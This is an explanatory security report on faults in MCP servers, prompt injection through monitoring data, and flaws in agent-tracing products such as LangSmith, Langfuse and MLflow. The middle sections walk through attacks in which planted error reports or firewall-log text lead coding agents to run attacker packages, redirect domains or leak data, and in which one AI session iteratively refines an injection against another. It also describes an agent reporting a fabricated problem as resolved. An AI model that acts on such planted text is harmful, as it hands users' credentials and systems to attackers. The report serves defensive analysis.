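Security tests of MCP servers have mostly found faults that web programmers have known about for decades, such as missing logins and outside input that ends up in a command. Researchers have confirmed about 300 such faults by running or probing the servers and flagged tens of thousands more by scanning source code. The larger totals are a poor measure of how many people are at risk, because many listed servers are duplicates, experiments or abandoned projects.

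### What changes when a service becomes an MCP server

Many MCP servers are thin wrappers around existing systems, such as a database, a cloud service or the computer's command line. A programmer used to decide when to call the database and which values to send it, but with the wrapper, a model makes both choices based on whatever text it is processing. An outsider who can add text to what the model processes may therefore influence values that the original code received only from its own developers.

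Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, point out that the MCP standard fixes the format of a tool call but doesn't limit what the tool can do, and that many servers in effect rely on the agent to write harmless arguments. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested four host applications, including Cursor and Claude Desktop, and found that they generally ran whichever tool the model selected without checking its arguments. Only Claude Desktop sometimes blocked a suspicious call. All four ask the user to approve each call by default, but users can turn this off.

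Wrapping can also change who can call the service. MCP's designers first had in mind local servers, which the host starts as child processes and outsiders can't reach. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, note that the first version of the standard did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. A revision in March 2025 added rules for logging in through OAuth, but login is still optional. If a developer moves a local server to a cloud platform without adding access controls, anyone on the internet can use it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) cites a warning that people confuse local and remote servers, and so misjudge what a server can do and who can reach it.

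### The recurring faults

A server with no authentication carries out requests from anyone who finds its address. Zhou and colleagues found one that a company had built for internal searches of its customer records. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2025-61510.

Another common fault is passing a caller's input unchecked to a database or a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Padilla found a document-search server vulnerable to SQL injection through its search text. Its maintainer has since released a patch. Sun and colleagues found a shell injection flaw in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop. Its file-writing tool put the file's path, unchecked, into a command that ran with full administrator rights inside bytebot's container, the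 isolated environment it works in. Nothing in the tool's description suggested that it used a shell.

Anthropic's filesystem server, which it published as a reference for other developers, had two flaws that let file paths escape the allowed folders. The server lets an agent read and write files, but only in folders the user has listed. In one flaw (CVE-2025-53110), the server checked only whether a requested path started with the text of an allowed path, so it also accepted a neighbouring folder whose name began with the allowed folder's name.

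The second flaw (CVE-2025-53109) involved symbolic links, which are disk entries that point to a file elsewhere. The server checked where a link led and rejected destinations outside the allowed folders, but its error handling treated the rejection as if the file didn't exist yet. The server then checked only the folder containing the link and allowed the request.

Beber's *EscapeRoute*, written for the security company Cymulate, showed that someone who could place such a link and get the agent to use it could read or change any file the server had rights to. On a Mac, they could use this access to make a program start at the user's next login. In one test, Claude pointed out that it had read a folder outside its list and that this might be a vulnerability, but the server had already returned the contents.

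Beber reported both flaws on March 30, 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the report on May 1 and released a fix on July 1 in version 2025.7.1, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) advises users to install. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives the link flaw a CVSS score of 7.3. Beber lists the same score for the other flaw, although the link flaw exposes far more of the disk.

Credentials with too much access make any of these faults worse, and can cause harm on their own. The directory mcp.so lets developers post sample settings for their servers. Li and Gao searched 5,659 of these samples and found nine GitHub access tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. Some developers had apparently misread a template and pasted in their own token, even though their servers had nothing to do with GitHub. Such a token could let a thief change its owner's public repositories, including the code of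 a harmless MCP server that other people were installing. When Li and Gao later repeated the search, they found only one token, which had expired.

### When the server attacks the client

The flaw in mcp-remote (CVE-2025-6514) let a server abuse its caller, the reverse of the cases above. The mcp-remote program lets hosts that can only start local servers connect to remote ones. If a remote server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of the login page, and mcp-remote opens that address on the user's computer.

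JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains that mcp-remote didn't check whether the address was an ordinary web address, so a hostile server could send text that Windows would run as a command. On macOS and Linux, the researchers could start programs but had only limited control over them. The user only had to connect to the hostile server. An attacker on the same network could also pose as a legitimate server if the connection was unencrypted.

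The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and has a CVSS score of 9.6. The maintainer, Glen Maddern, fixed it in version 0.1.16. JFrog describes it as the first real-world case in which connecting to an untrusted remote server led to full control of the client's computer.

### What Padilla found on live servers

For *Exposed by Design*, published in August 2026, Padilla tested MCP servers running on the internet. A program called Petrel gathered addresses from eleven sources, including MCP directories, software registries, public records of website certificates, and search engines for internet-connected machines. It sent each address an MCP opening message and kept those that gave a valid reply. Four runs between July 15 and July 24 confirmed 640 different servers.

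A second program, Corvus, then tested 414 of them. The rest had rejected its messages, answered in a form it couldn't use or gone offline. Thirteen of its 34 test modules only examine a server's description of itself, while the other 21 send requests and look for telltale responses, such as an unusually large reply or a long delay. Padilla left out tests that could have overloaded a server. The table shows how many servers Corvus flagged, and a server can be counted in more than one row.

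| Fault | Servers flagged | Share of 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak authentication, chiefly no OAuth | 380 | 91.8% |
| Accepts malformed messages | 52 | 12.6% |
| Tool descriptions that could mislead a model | 47 | 11.4% |
| Input reaches a shell or database | 38 | 9.2% |
| Skips checks on the form of its input | 31 | 7.5% |
| Fetches internal network addresses for a caller | 29 | 7.0% |
| File or resource addresses escape their limits | 24 | 5.8% |
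| Output that can carry a prompt injection | 22 | 5.3% |
| Reveals keys or tokens | 18 | 4.3% |
| Signs of risky software dependencies | 14 | 3.4% |

These flags are automated, and Padilla asks readers to treat them as estimates because nobody has yet measured the modules' error rates. Padilla reviewed the high-confidence findings by hand and, for the more serious ones, built and ran a harmless demonstration against the live server. Padilla confirmed 68 vulnerabilities this way and reported them to the maintainers. The nine rows below authentication total 275 flags, so most flags were not confirmed as vulnerabilities.

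The 91.8% is the share of servers without OAuth, which includes servers that require a secret key instead, but Padilla's discussion calls all of them "unauthenticated". In the one run that counted servers whose tools needed no credential at all, 106 out of 464 (23%) fit that description. The share that is open in practice may be higher, because some servers had empty or predictable tokens. Padilla also writes that the tests covered only servers with no authentication requirement. That seems inconsistent with the keys and OAuth logins recorded among them, and if it is true, the 91.8% is nearly meaningless as a measure of servers in general.

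OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues examined the logins of 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each.

Padilla's most alarming finding is that 687 tools appeared to run shell commands without asking for a credential. Padilla identified them mainly from their names, descriptions and declared inputs. Some may be confined to a container that holds nothing valuable, and one server can offer many such tools, so the number of computers at risk is probably much smaller than 687. But if a tool does what its description says, an attacker can use it to run commands without exploiting a bug.

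One of the three published examples rests on weaker evidence than Padilla suggests. A document-processing server would fetch any address a caller named. When Padilla named the internal address from which programs on Amazon's cloud obtain credentials, the reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a comparison request. Padilla concluded that the credentials were accessible, but the delay shows only that the server tried to connect. The service at that address normally responds almost at once, so a long wait could equally mean that nothing responded. The server still needed the fix it received, a list of approved addresses.

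### What source code can and can't show

Padilla contrasts these live tests with Li and Gao's study of 67,057 entries in six MCP registries, the largest by number of entries. Li and Gao never contacted a running server, but they did download code and search it for risky patterns with a program called Semgrep. They counted a server as vulnerable if the code behind any of its tools contained such a pattern. Padilla describes their work as confined to registry entries, which leaves out this code analysis.

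Li and Gao's scan flagged 833 servers. It covered only code listed in four of the registries, and they could not extract tools from all of that code, so dividing 833 by 67,057 would understate the rate. Among the servers they analysed, the share flagged ranged from 1.2% in one registry to 4.4% in another. To check the method, they read the code of 41 flagged servers and judged 37 vulnerable.

A scan of code can cover servers that a live test can't reach, including local ones, which Padilla thinks may be the majority. But it can't show whether an operator put a login in front of the server, or whether anyone runs it. A live test catches mistakes in how someone set up a server, but it can miss a flaw that no test message triggers.

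Sun and colleagues combined the two approaches. They searched the code of 39,884 MCP projects for paths from a tool's input to a shell, a network request or a file. They then ran the suspect servers themselves and tried to trigger each flaw through a prompt to a model, revising the prompt after each failure. They excluded tools whose stated purpose is to run commands. They found 106 previously unknown flaws, all confirmed with a model choosing the tool and writing the arguments, and 67 of these had CVE numbers by publication. Triggering a flaw this way is much stronger evidence than finding a pattern in code. The count of 106 is a minimum, because the method missed 7.7% of known flaws in the researchers' evaluation.

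### Tools that are harmless alone and dangerous together

These tests all examine one tool at a time, or nearly so, but agents use tools in sequence. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) sorts tools by the role they could play in data theft: taking in an attacker's text, collecting private data, or sending data out. A single server may offer all three kinds, each for a legitimate purpose.

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, built SCAN-MCP to look for such combinations. Ordinary analysis programs trace calls between functions, so they can't find combinations of tools that no code connects. A model or user connects the tools by deciding to call one after the other.

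SCAN-MCP first locates the code behind each tool. A language model then summarises what untrusted data the tool takes in and what sensitive operations it performs. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model judges whether the first could supply something the second uses, such as a file, or make the second possible. Conventional code then keeps only sequences of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input and end in an operation that could do damage. A model drafts a test for each remaining sequence and states the effect the test should have, such as the creation of a particular file.

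Such filtering is needed because the number of possible tool sequences grows quickly with the number of tools. A server with $n$ tools has $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, which is 72 for nine tools. Counting all sequences of two, three or four different tools raises that to 3,600. A server with 22 tools has 185,262 such sequences, far too many to review by hand.

Zha and colleagues collected 17,972 candidate projects between April and July 2025. After removing dead links, projects without tools and 702 duplicates, they had 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports about them, and 8,422 of those reports involved a sequence of tools.

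The researchers then drew a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by source and programming language, and tried to reproduce all 150 reports about them on isolated virtual machines. They counted a report as confirmed only if the stated effect occurred.

| Type of report | Reports in the sample | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 130 | 105 | 81% |
| Sequence of tools | 20 | 19 | 95% |
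| All | 150 | 124 | 83% |

The 17% that failed includes reports the researchers couldn't test because they lacked a login or storage service the server needed, so the rate of false reports may be lower than 17%. They also ran the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed sequences alone, from the same starting state. It never produced the effect, which is good evidence that the danger came from the combination of tools.

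One sequence combined three tools from a widely used server for controlling a browser. The tools open web pages, click on them and upload files. If the page belongs to an attacker and the agent chooses a private file on the user's computer, the sequence sends that file to the attacker. The researchers confirmed this in an isolated environment. Individually, opening a page and clicking a button seem to affect only the browser, and uploading a file is a normal part of using the web.

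They reported the problem to the vendor, which at first considered it outside the project's security scope. That response is understandable, because each tool worked as intended and the harm depended on what the agent did with them. About two weeks later, the vendor fixed the problem by changing how the upload tool handled file paths. The fix shows that a server's author can still reduce this risk by limiting which files the upload tool can access.

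In another case, a command tool blocked dangerous commands but didn't check files that a second tool could write, so the two together could perform actions that the command tool alone would block.

SCAN-MCP covers only tools within one server, but a host often connects to several. Li and Gao found that a tool description from a malicious server could make the model use another server's email tool to send a message to the attacker instead of the intended recipient. The model only had to read the description, and the malicious tool never ran. The attack worked on three of the four hosts in most of their tests, but newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, which dated from 2024 and 2025.

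### How far to trust the counts

Zha and colleagues warn against applying the 83% rate to all 27,123 reports, which would suggest that MCP servers contain about 22,000 vulnerabilities. The sample differed from the full collection, with 1.5 reports per server compared with 2.7 overall, and sequences made up 13% of its reports compared with 31% overall. Servers with 50 or more tools accounted for nearly a third of all sequence reports, but none of the 20 that the researchers checked came from such a server. The 95% rate for sequences is also based on 19 confirmed cases from only nine servers.

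Duplicates inflate most of the totals. Guo, Hao and colleagues found that 41.9% of projects appeared in more than one MCP marketplace (*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, 2025). Li and Gao's 833 is the sum of figures for four registries, so it probably counts some servers more than once. Zhou and colleagues removed repeated combinations of network address and port, but one deployment can have several addresses. When they examined 1,118 servers with OAuth more closely, they discarded 387 as redundant. Zha and colleagues removed duplicate servers, but several of their reports can still describe the same underlying mistake.

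Many listed servers also have few users or none. Guo and colleagues judged more than half the marketplace entries they collected to be invalid or of little value, including placeholders, copies and abandoned projects. They report that 21.9% of the servers they kept had been inactive for over a year, but MCP was only about ten months old when the study appeared, so even these entries look doubtful. In Padilla's tests, 193 of 464 live servers disappeared within three days, which suggests that many were previews or test runs rather than servers in use. The servers that Padilla rated critical disappeared less often (nine of 41).

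Zhou and colleagues come closest to showing what servers without authentication expose. Of the 7,973 live servers they found, 40.55% offered tools without authentication. Most of a random sample of these were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data; the customer database was the exception. A server that only offers public documentation may not need a login, so the 40.55% figure measures how often developers omit authentication rather than how often the omission exposes anyone.

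How many flagged faults researchers confirm depends heavily on what they accept as proof. Li and Gao read the code of flagged servers and judged 90% of those they checked to be vulnerable. Zha and colleagues ran the same scanner, Semgrep, on their own sample and could reproduce only 27 of its 141 reports, or 19%. The two groups applied it differently, and Li and Gao kept only results in a tool's own code. But much of the gap probably comes from the standard of proof, since code that looks dangerous can be harmless when it runs.

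| Study | What it examined | How the researchers confirmed a fault | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | Code of servers in four registries | Reading the code | 37 of 41 checked |
| Zha and colleagues | Code of 10,121 servers | Calling the tools on an isolated machine | 124 of 150 checked |
| Sun and colleagues | Code of 39,884 projects | Having a model call the tools on a test server | 106 |
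| Padilla | 414 live servers | Probing the server and reviewing the response by hand | 68 |

Even the sandbox tests did not reproduce a complete attack. Zha and colleagues called the tools directly, without a model, which showed that a sequence of calls works but not that an attacker could persuade a model to make them. Sun and colleagues used a model but wrote its prompts themselves, which is easier than influencing it through a web page.

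The number of published CVEs is also a poor measure of danger. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE records and, as of February 2026, kept 24 after removing those that used "MCP" to mean something else or otherwise didn't fit. Most were high or critical in severity, and most involved commands, file paths or running an attacker's code. By May, Sun and colleagues alone had 67 CVE numbers. The count was higher because more servers had been searched, not because MCP servers had become several times more dangerous in three months.

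None of these counts account for how many people use the software. Hundreds of flaws in abandoned projects may matter less than one in mcp-remote, which companies such as Cloudflare, in their official guides, told developers to install.

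## Can the monitoring data an agent reads be used to control it?

Attackers can control an agent through monitoring data if they can write to that data and the agent can act on what it reads. Error trackers and firewall logs accept text from anyone on the internet, and many developers now ask coding agents to read those records and fix the problems they find. The attack works even if the MCP server has none of the faults that scans look for, because the server is returning the data it is supposed to return.

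### Why monitoring systems accept text from strangers

The company Sentry makes software that collects error reports from other companies' websites and apps. When a script on a shop's checkout page crashes, the crash happens in the customer's browser, so the browser has to send the report. The page's code includes a Data Source Name (DSN) for this purpose, an address with a key that specifies where to send reports and which project they belong to. Anyone who views the page's code can copy the DSN.

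Sentry has always been open about this. Its *Data Source Name (DSN)* page describes the keys as "safe to keep public" because they can submit reports but can't read any. The page acknowledges that anyone with a DSN can send an organisation reports containing whatever they like, but calls this abuse rare. A reply in *DSN private/public*, an older thread on Sentry's forum, explains that a key in a website's code can't be hidden, so Sentry doesn't tell customers to treat it as a secret. Another thread, *How does Sentry prevent spammers?*, says that fake reports can't be prevented automatically, but that nobody had raised them as a practical problem and customers had more trouble with genuine crash reports that contained nothing useful.

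That view was reasonable when people read the reports. A fake report might waste a programmer's time, but an agent with command-line access may carry out whatever the report recommends. In the laptop example, which uses invented figures, the error log had an effort of 2 because the attacker had to trigger an error in the developer's application. With a public key, the attacker can skip the application and write the report directly. If the effort falls to 1, the log's contribution to the attack surface doubles from 3 to 6.

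Firewall logs have a similar weakness. A web application firewall blocks requests that look like attacks and records them so that security staff can see what someone tried. The record is useful only if it includes text from the request, so the attacker writes part of the log even when the firewall blocks the attack. Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), lists other records that outsiders can write to, including support tickets, fraud alerts and the mailboxes where people report phishing.

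### Agentjacking

Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection for AI agents, described an attack it named agentjacking in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026). Its researchers took a DSN from a website's public code and used it to send Sentry a fake error report. Part of the report imitated Sentry's own advice on fixing errors and recommended running a software package that Tenet controlled.

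When a developer then asked a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server, took the fake advice as genuine and ran the package with the developer's permissions. Tenet's package was a harmless test, but a malicious one could have stolen cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials from the developer's machine.

Sentry's server only supplied the text. The agent ran the package with its own command-line tool, so the danger came from combining the two. SCAN-MCP would have missed this combination, because it compares only tools on the same server.

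Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, and on Windows, macOS and automated cloud systems. Tenet's headline figures each measure something different.

The largest figure comes from *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026), which reports that Tenet found 2,388 organisations with valid DSNs in public view, 71 of them among the million most popular websites. A DSN is a public Sentry key that lets anyone submit reports, so an attacker could send a fake report to any of these organisations. The count doesn't show how many of them let an agent read the reports, or let that agent run commands. It is also surely far too low as a count of public DSNs, since any website that uses Sentry in the browser has one.

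Tenet's success rate was 85%, but the number of attempts is unclear. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives the rate for several popular agents combined and mentions tests on "over 100 real-world targets". Callahan gives the same rate for Claude Code alone. Tenet reports that more than 100 agents acted on the fake errors. If so, the 100-odd targets can't be the total number of attempts. If those agents account for all the successes, an 85% rate implies nearly 120 attempts or more.

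The agents that ran the test package belonged to more than 100 real organisations, including a company worth about $250 billion. Tenet calls this controlled testing, but neither Hackread nor Infosecurity Magazine mentions whether the organisations had agreed to it. If they had, some may have set up their agents for the test, so the result might not show what happens in ordinary work.

None of these figures counts victims of a criminal attack. Tenet has shown convincingly that the attack works, but the number of organisations where it would work today is unknown.

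### GhostJacking

Tenet extended the method to Cloudflare, which protects websites and carries about a fifth of web traffic, and to the monitoring service Datadog. It called the extended attack GhostJacking and presented the results on August 9, 2026, at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas.

For Cloudflare, the attacker sends a request that the firewall is certain to block. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* explains that the request contains text made to look like a security scanner's report of a problem with the website's DNS settings. When someone asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent changes the settings to fix the supposed problem. Visitors and email then go to the attacker's domain, and the agent reports the problem as resolved.

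This attack doesn't need a command line. In Tenet's demonstration, it was enough that the agent could read Cloudflare's logs and change Cloudflare's settings.

| Platform | How the attacker's text got in | What happened in the test | What Tenet found in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | The log of blocked requests | The agent redirected the website's domain | At least 48 organisations with a setup that might be susceptible |
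| Datadog | A key meant for a website's front end | The agent ran the attacker's package and leaked cloud credentials | More than 2,700 exposed keys |
| Sentry | A public DSN | Sentry's own agent passed the fake fix to a coding agent, which ran the package | 2,388 organisations with exposed DSNs |

The Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model. If that means there were only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The result also applies only to that model and setup, and newer models may be more or less vulnerable.

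Estimates of how many organisations are exposed vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by saying that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This seems to be a misreading of market share, since the article later says that 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A customer is exposed only if it also lets an agent read the logs and act on them. Forkast reports the talk's estimate of more than 15,000 exposed organisations. SC Media reports 48 organisations, which is the most informative figure because Tenet tied it to a particular way of connecting agents to Cloudflare. Even those organisations may require a person to approve each change.

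The Sentry part of the talk showed how one agent's analysis can mislead another. Sentry's agent, Seer, reads error reports and works out their likely cause. Sentry's *Coding Agents* explains that customers can have this analysis "sent directly to the agent", meaning a coding agent that then writes a fix. In Tenet's test, Seer read the fake report and presented the attacker's remedy as its own conclusion. Cursor received that conclusion from Sentry and ran the attacker's package.

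Seer makes the attack harder to stop because it hides where the text came from. A cautious coding agent might distrust the contents of an error report but still rely on Sentry's analysis of it. Once Seer has repeated the attacker's advice in that analysis, distrusting the report no longer protects the agent or its user.

All the reported GhostJacking attacks were laboratory tests, according to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*.

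### Why telling the agent to ignore the data did not work

In its agentjacking tests, Tenet gave the agents detailed instructions to ignore untrusted data, but they still ran the package. Tenet concluded that "you cannot fix this with a better prompt," Callahan reports.

The instruction is hard to follow because the model first has to work out which data is untrusted. The fake report came from a service the developer had chosen, in response to the developer's own request, and it looked like that service's usual advice. Tenet points out that the agent can't check whether a report came from a real crash.

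The agent can't ignore the report either, because the developer has asked it to deal with the errors. If a genuine report shows that a program crashed because a library was missing, the right response may be to install that library. Installing a malicious package named in a fake report is the same kind of action, so a rule against acting on reports would also prevent many legitimate repairs.

Even if the model recognises that a stranger wrote the text, it may not give the developer's warning priority over it, because nothing enforces a boundary between the two inside the prompt.

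An attacker can also refine an attack in private, so the victim would see only the final version. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a test in which Tenet used one AI session to devise an attack on another. Whenever the target refused, its explanation revealed what wording it would accept, and the first session revised the attack until it worked.

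The press accounts of the agentjacking tests don't give a separate success rate for agents with the warning, so it may have prevented some attacks even though it failed to prevent others. Tenet includes a warning in agent-jackstop, its free set of protective settings for Cursor and Claude Code, but combines it with human approval of commands and limits on network access.

### GrafanaGhost

GrafanaGhost is an attack that used the monitoring program Grafana to steal data without running any commands. Many companies use Grafana to view logs and measurements, sometimes alongside financial and customer records, and it includes an AI assistant. Noma Security published the attack on April 7, 2026, in a post that Secure Blink's *Grafana Ghost raises the alarm* credits to Sasi Levi.

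According to Particle.news' *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Lets AI Features Leak Data From Grafana*, the attacker requested a specially written web address, and its text ended up in the company's logs. When the assistant processed the log entry, the text got past the model's safeguards and made the assistant try to display an image from the attacker's server. The request for that image included the company's data in its address. Grafana's check on image addresses should have prevented this, but it was faulty.

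Accounts differ on how the instructions got in. daily.dev's *Grafana patches AI bug that could have leaked user data* says they were on a web page the attacker controlled, although it agrees that the theft could happen while someone was browsing logs. If so, GrafanaGhost is less clearly a case of poisoned monitoring data, but the data would leave the same way.

Noma reported the flaw to Grafana before publishing it. Grafana's developers confirmed it and released a fix, and Noma praised their cooperation in SiliconANGLE (2026). But the companies disagree about how serious the flaw was. Grafana says that an attack needed significant user involvement and that the assistant warned the user about the instructions. Noma says the attack took fewer than two steps and gave no visible warning. eSecurity Planet's *GrafanaGhost Flaw Allows Silent Data Exfiltration* says the theft needed no user interaction,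 a slightly stronger claim than Noma made in its reply to Grafana. Noma had not seen anyone use the attack outside its research.

Grafana stopped the data from escaping by fixing its own image-display code. The fix doesn't make the model better at recognising hostile text, so a log entry may still be able to distort the assistant's answers.

### Who should fix it?

Tenet reported agentjacking to Sentry on June 3, 2026. By Tenet's account, Sentry's leadership acknowledged the findings that day but declined to fix the underlying problem, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter for one piece of text that Tenet had used in its tests, but an attacker could avoid the filter by changing the wording.

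Sentry can reasonably argue that it can't keep fake reports out. Its customers' websites need to accept reports from any visitor's browser, and a hostile visitor can send the same kind of message as an honest one. A broad filter would also cause trouble, because real error reports often contain code and commands that programmers need to see. Unlike Grafana, Sentry doesn't control the developer's command line, where the harm occurs.

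Sentry's MCP server could still put visitors' text, stripped of formatting, in a separate, clearly labelled field. The fake advice was persuasive partly because it reached the agent in the same form as Sentry's real advice. A label wouldn't reliably stop a model from following the text, but the agent's host could use it to require approval for any later command.

Callahan blames MCP's design and says that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, classified agentjacking as a systemic weakness of MCP. This puts too much blame on the protocol, because an agent that read the same report through an ordinary command-line program would face the same problem.

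Tenet argues that the weakness lies in how agents handle the output of their tools. It wants software to monitor what an agent is about to do and block dangerous actions, and it sells a similar product. Still, the agent's maker can prevent the harm more easily than Sentry can, because it decides whether the agent may run a command straight after reading a stranger's text. It can also protect users of every monitoring service, not only Sentry's.

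Users share some of the responsibility because they choose what the agent can access and whether it has to ask first. Sentry describes its MCP service as "primarily designed for human-in-the-loop coding agents", which implies that a person will check the agent's work. But a developer may approve a harmful command if it looks like Sentry's official advice. Users can also limit which reports the agent sees. Sentry's documentation recommends separate projects, each with its own DSN, for an application's browser code and server code, so a company could let its agent read only the server project. That project's DSN doesn't have to be public, although its errors may still contain text that visitors typed.

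Sentry's position is weakest for Seer, its own agent. Seer reads Sentry's data, and Sentry offers to send Seer's conclusions straight to a coding agent. Sentry may be unable to tell a fake crash from a real one, but it can decide whether Seer may recommend running a package mentioned only in a stranger's report.

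## What goes wrong in the systems that record what agents do?

Tracing systems can leak the records and keys they store, or run code an attacker sends them. Between January and July 2026, researchers and vendors published flaws of all these kinds in three products, LangSmith, Langfuse and MLflow. Most were common web security flaws, but they matter more in a tracing server because it collects in one place what an agent has read, written and done across many other systems.

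### How tracing works

A developer traces an agent by adding a library to the application that runs it. When the agent starts a step, such as calling a model or a tool, the library records the time, the input and the earlier step that led to it. When the step ends, the library adds the output and sends a copy of the record to the tracing server.

*Traces of RCE* (Silaghi, 2026) describes how Langfuse, an open-source product, organises these copies. Each trace covers one request to the application and contains the steps as a tree. A step's record can also include the model's name and settings, the cost, the duration and the tools available to the model. Staff can search the traces to find out where a request went wrong, score the replies, or try a prompt again on a different model.

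When a customer asks a shop's support agent about a late refund, the trace will probably contain the customer's message, the company's private instructions to the model, the database query the agent wrote, the customer record that came back, and the reply. The customer sees only the reply. Miggo Security's *Hack the AI Brain* reports that LangChain's LangSmith handles nearly a billion events a day and that its traces can reveal database queries, customer records and source code. If an agent opens a settings file that contains a password, the trace can include the password too.

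The server often also stores customers' model access keys, because it has to call a model to score replies automatically or rerun a prompt. Model providers use these keys to identify and bill customers.

A tracing server also has to accept data from many senders, because dozens of copies of an application may run on different machines. Langfuse takes traces from its own library and from any program that uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry. Senders need a secret project key, whereas Sentry's DSN is public. But the key only proves which project a sender belongs to, and the server still has to process whatever names and values the trace contains.

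### The disclosed flaws

| Flaw | CVSS score | Login the attacker needed | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith's library sent traces to an address in a request header (CVE-2026-25528) | 5.8 | None | Python 0.4.10 to before 0.6.3; JavaScript 0.3.41 to before 0.4.6 | Python 0.6.3; JavaScript 0.4.6 |
| LangSmith Studio sent login tokens to an address in a link (CVE-2026-25750) | 8.5 | None, but the victim had to be logged in | Cloud service until December 2025; self-hosted before 0.12.71 | 0.12.71 |
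| Langfuse sent a stored model key to a new address (CVE-2026-41487) | 5.3 or 5.4 | Project member | 3.68.0 to before 3.167.0 | 3.167.0 |
| MLflow didn't check permissions on traces (CVE-2025-15381) | 8.1 or 7.1 | Any account | Up to at least 3.8.1 | None named |
| MLflow didn't check permissions on traces (CVE-2026-8147) | Rated "high" | Any account | Before 3.14.0 | 3.14.0 |
| MLflow skipped the login for some requests (CVE-2026-2652) | 8.6 | None | 3.9.0 and earlier | 3.10.0 |
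| Langfuse's trace handling allowed code execution | None published | Project key, and sometimes a member's login | 3.167.4 tested | 3.168.0 |

The scores are only roughly comparable, because the 8.5 and the 5.3 use a newer version of CVSS than the others.

### Letting an outsider choose the destination

One request often passes through several services. To join their steps into a single trace, each service sends tracing details to the next in a header of its web request. LangSmith's library also read from this header the addresses of additional servers to send a copy of the trace to, and it didn't check them, according to OSV's *LangSmith Client SDK Affected by Server-Side Request Forgery via Tracing Header Injection* (2026). An outsider could send the application a request with their own server listed in the header and receive the resulting trace. They could also make the application send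 requests to addresses inside the company's network.

An application was at risk only if it read tracing headers from untrusted traffic, either directly or through a LangSmith component that does so automatically. OSV's *CVE-2026-25528* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 5.8, based on a small loss of confidential data. That is defensible, since the attacker seems to get only the trace of their own request. In the shop example, though, this trace would include the company's private instructions and every record the agent looked up, even if the agent left them out of its reply.

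The fixed library ignores any address or key in the header and accepts only a short list of harmless fields. Developers who couldn't update immediately could remove the header from outside requests.

LangSmith Studio, a web interface for developers, had a similar flaw. A link to Studio could specify which server the page should fetch data from, so that developers could use their own deployments. The page didn't check the address before sending that server the user's login token. An attacker who received the token could read the victim's traces, change settings or delete projects. MITRE's *LangSmith Studio has URL Parameter Injection Vulnerability that Enables Token Theft* (2026) notes that the tokens expired after five minutes, but an attacker could repeat the attack on the same person.

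In the official record, MITRE describes a user who clicks a malicious link. But Miggo Security, which found the flaw, says that visiting a hostile website was enough, because a script there could open the link. Miggo's account is plausible, since websites can normally send a browser to any address. If it is right, avoiding suspicious links in emails would have given only partial protection.

MITRE and Miggo Security also disagree about what version 0.12.71 refers to. MITRE says it is the version of the Helm chart, the package that administrators use to install LangSmith on their own servers. Miggo says it is the version of LangSmith itself and that the matching chart is 0.12.33. Miggo reported the flaw on December 1, 2025, and gives both December 15 and December 20 as the date of the cloud fix. Studio now sends tokens only to servers the user has approved in the account's settings.

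A flaw in Langfuse let ordinary project members obtain a model access key that they were not supposed to see. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-41487*, a member could ask to change the address of an existing model connection. Langfuse then tested the new address by sending it a request that included the stored key. If the address belonged to the member, they received the key.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41487* scores the flaw at 5.4, and the Nixpkgs security tracker lists 5.3. The scores are modest partly because an attacker needs a member's account. But a stolen key also works outside Langfuse, where its permissions don't apply, and the thief can use the key at the company's expense. Upgrading doesn't cancel a stolen key, so a company that suspects theft also has to replace the key.

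Langfuse was a confused deputy here, because it used its own access to the key on behalf of someone who had none. Langfuse's *Responsible Disclosure* page lists later fixes for the same mistake in two other features. In one, a user could change the address of an outgoing web request and Langfuse would keep the secret headers meant for the old address. In the other, Langfuse reused a storage key after someone changed the storage location. A more general remedy would be to tie each secret to its destination and delete the secret whenever the destination changes.

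### Permission checks that missed the traces

MLflow is an open-source program that stores traces in groups called experiments. Its optional login system, basic-auth, lets an administrator decide who can see each experiment. GCVE's *Unauthorized Access to Tracing and Assessment Endpoints in mlflow/mlflow* (2026) reports that MLflow did not apply these permissions to traces. Anyone with an account could read trace information from experiments they had no right to see, and could add assessments, which are judgements on an agent's work.

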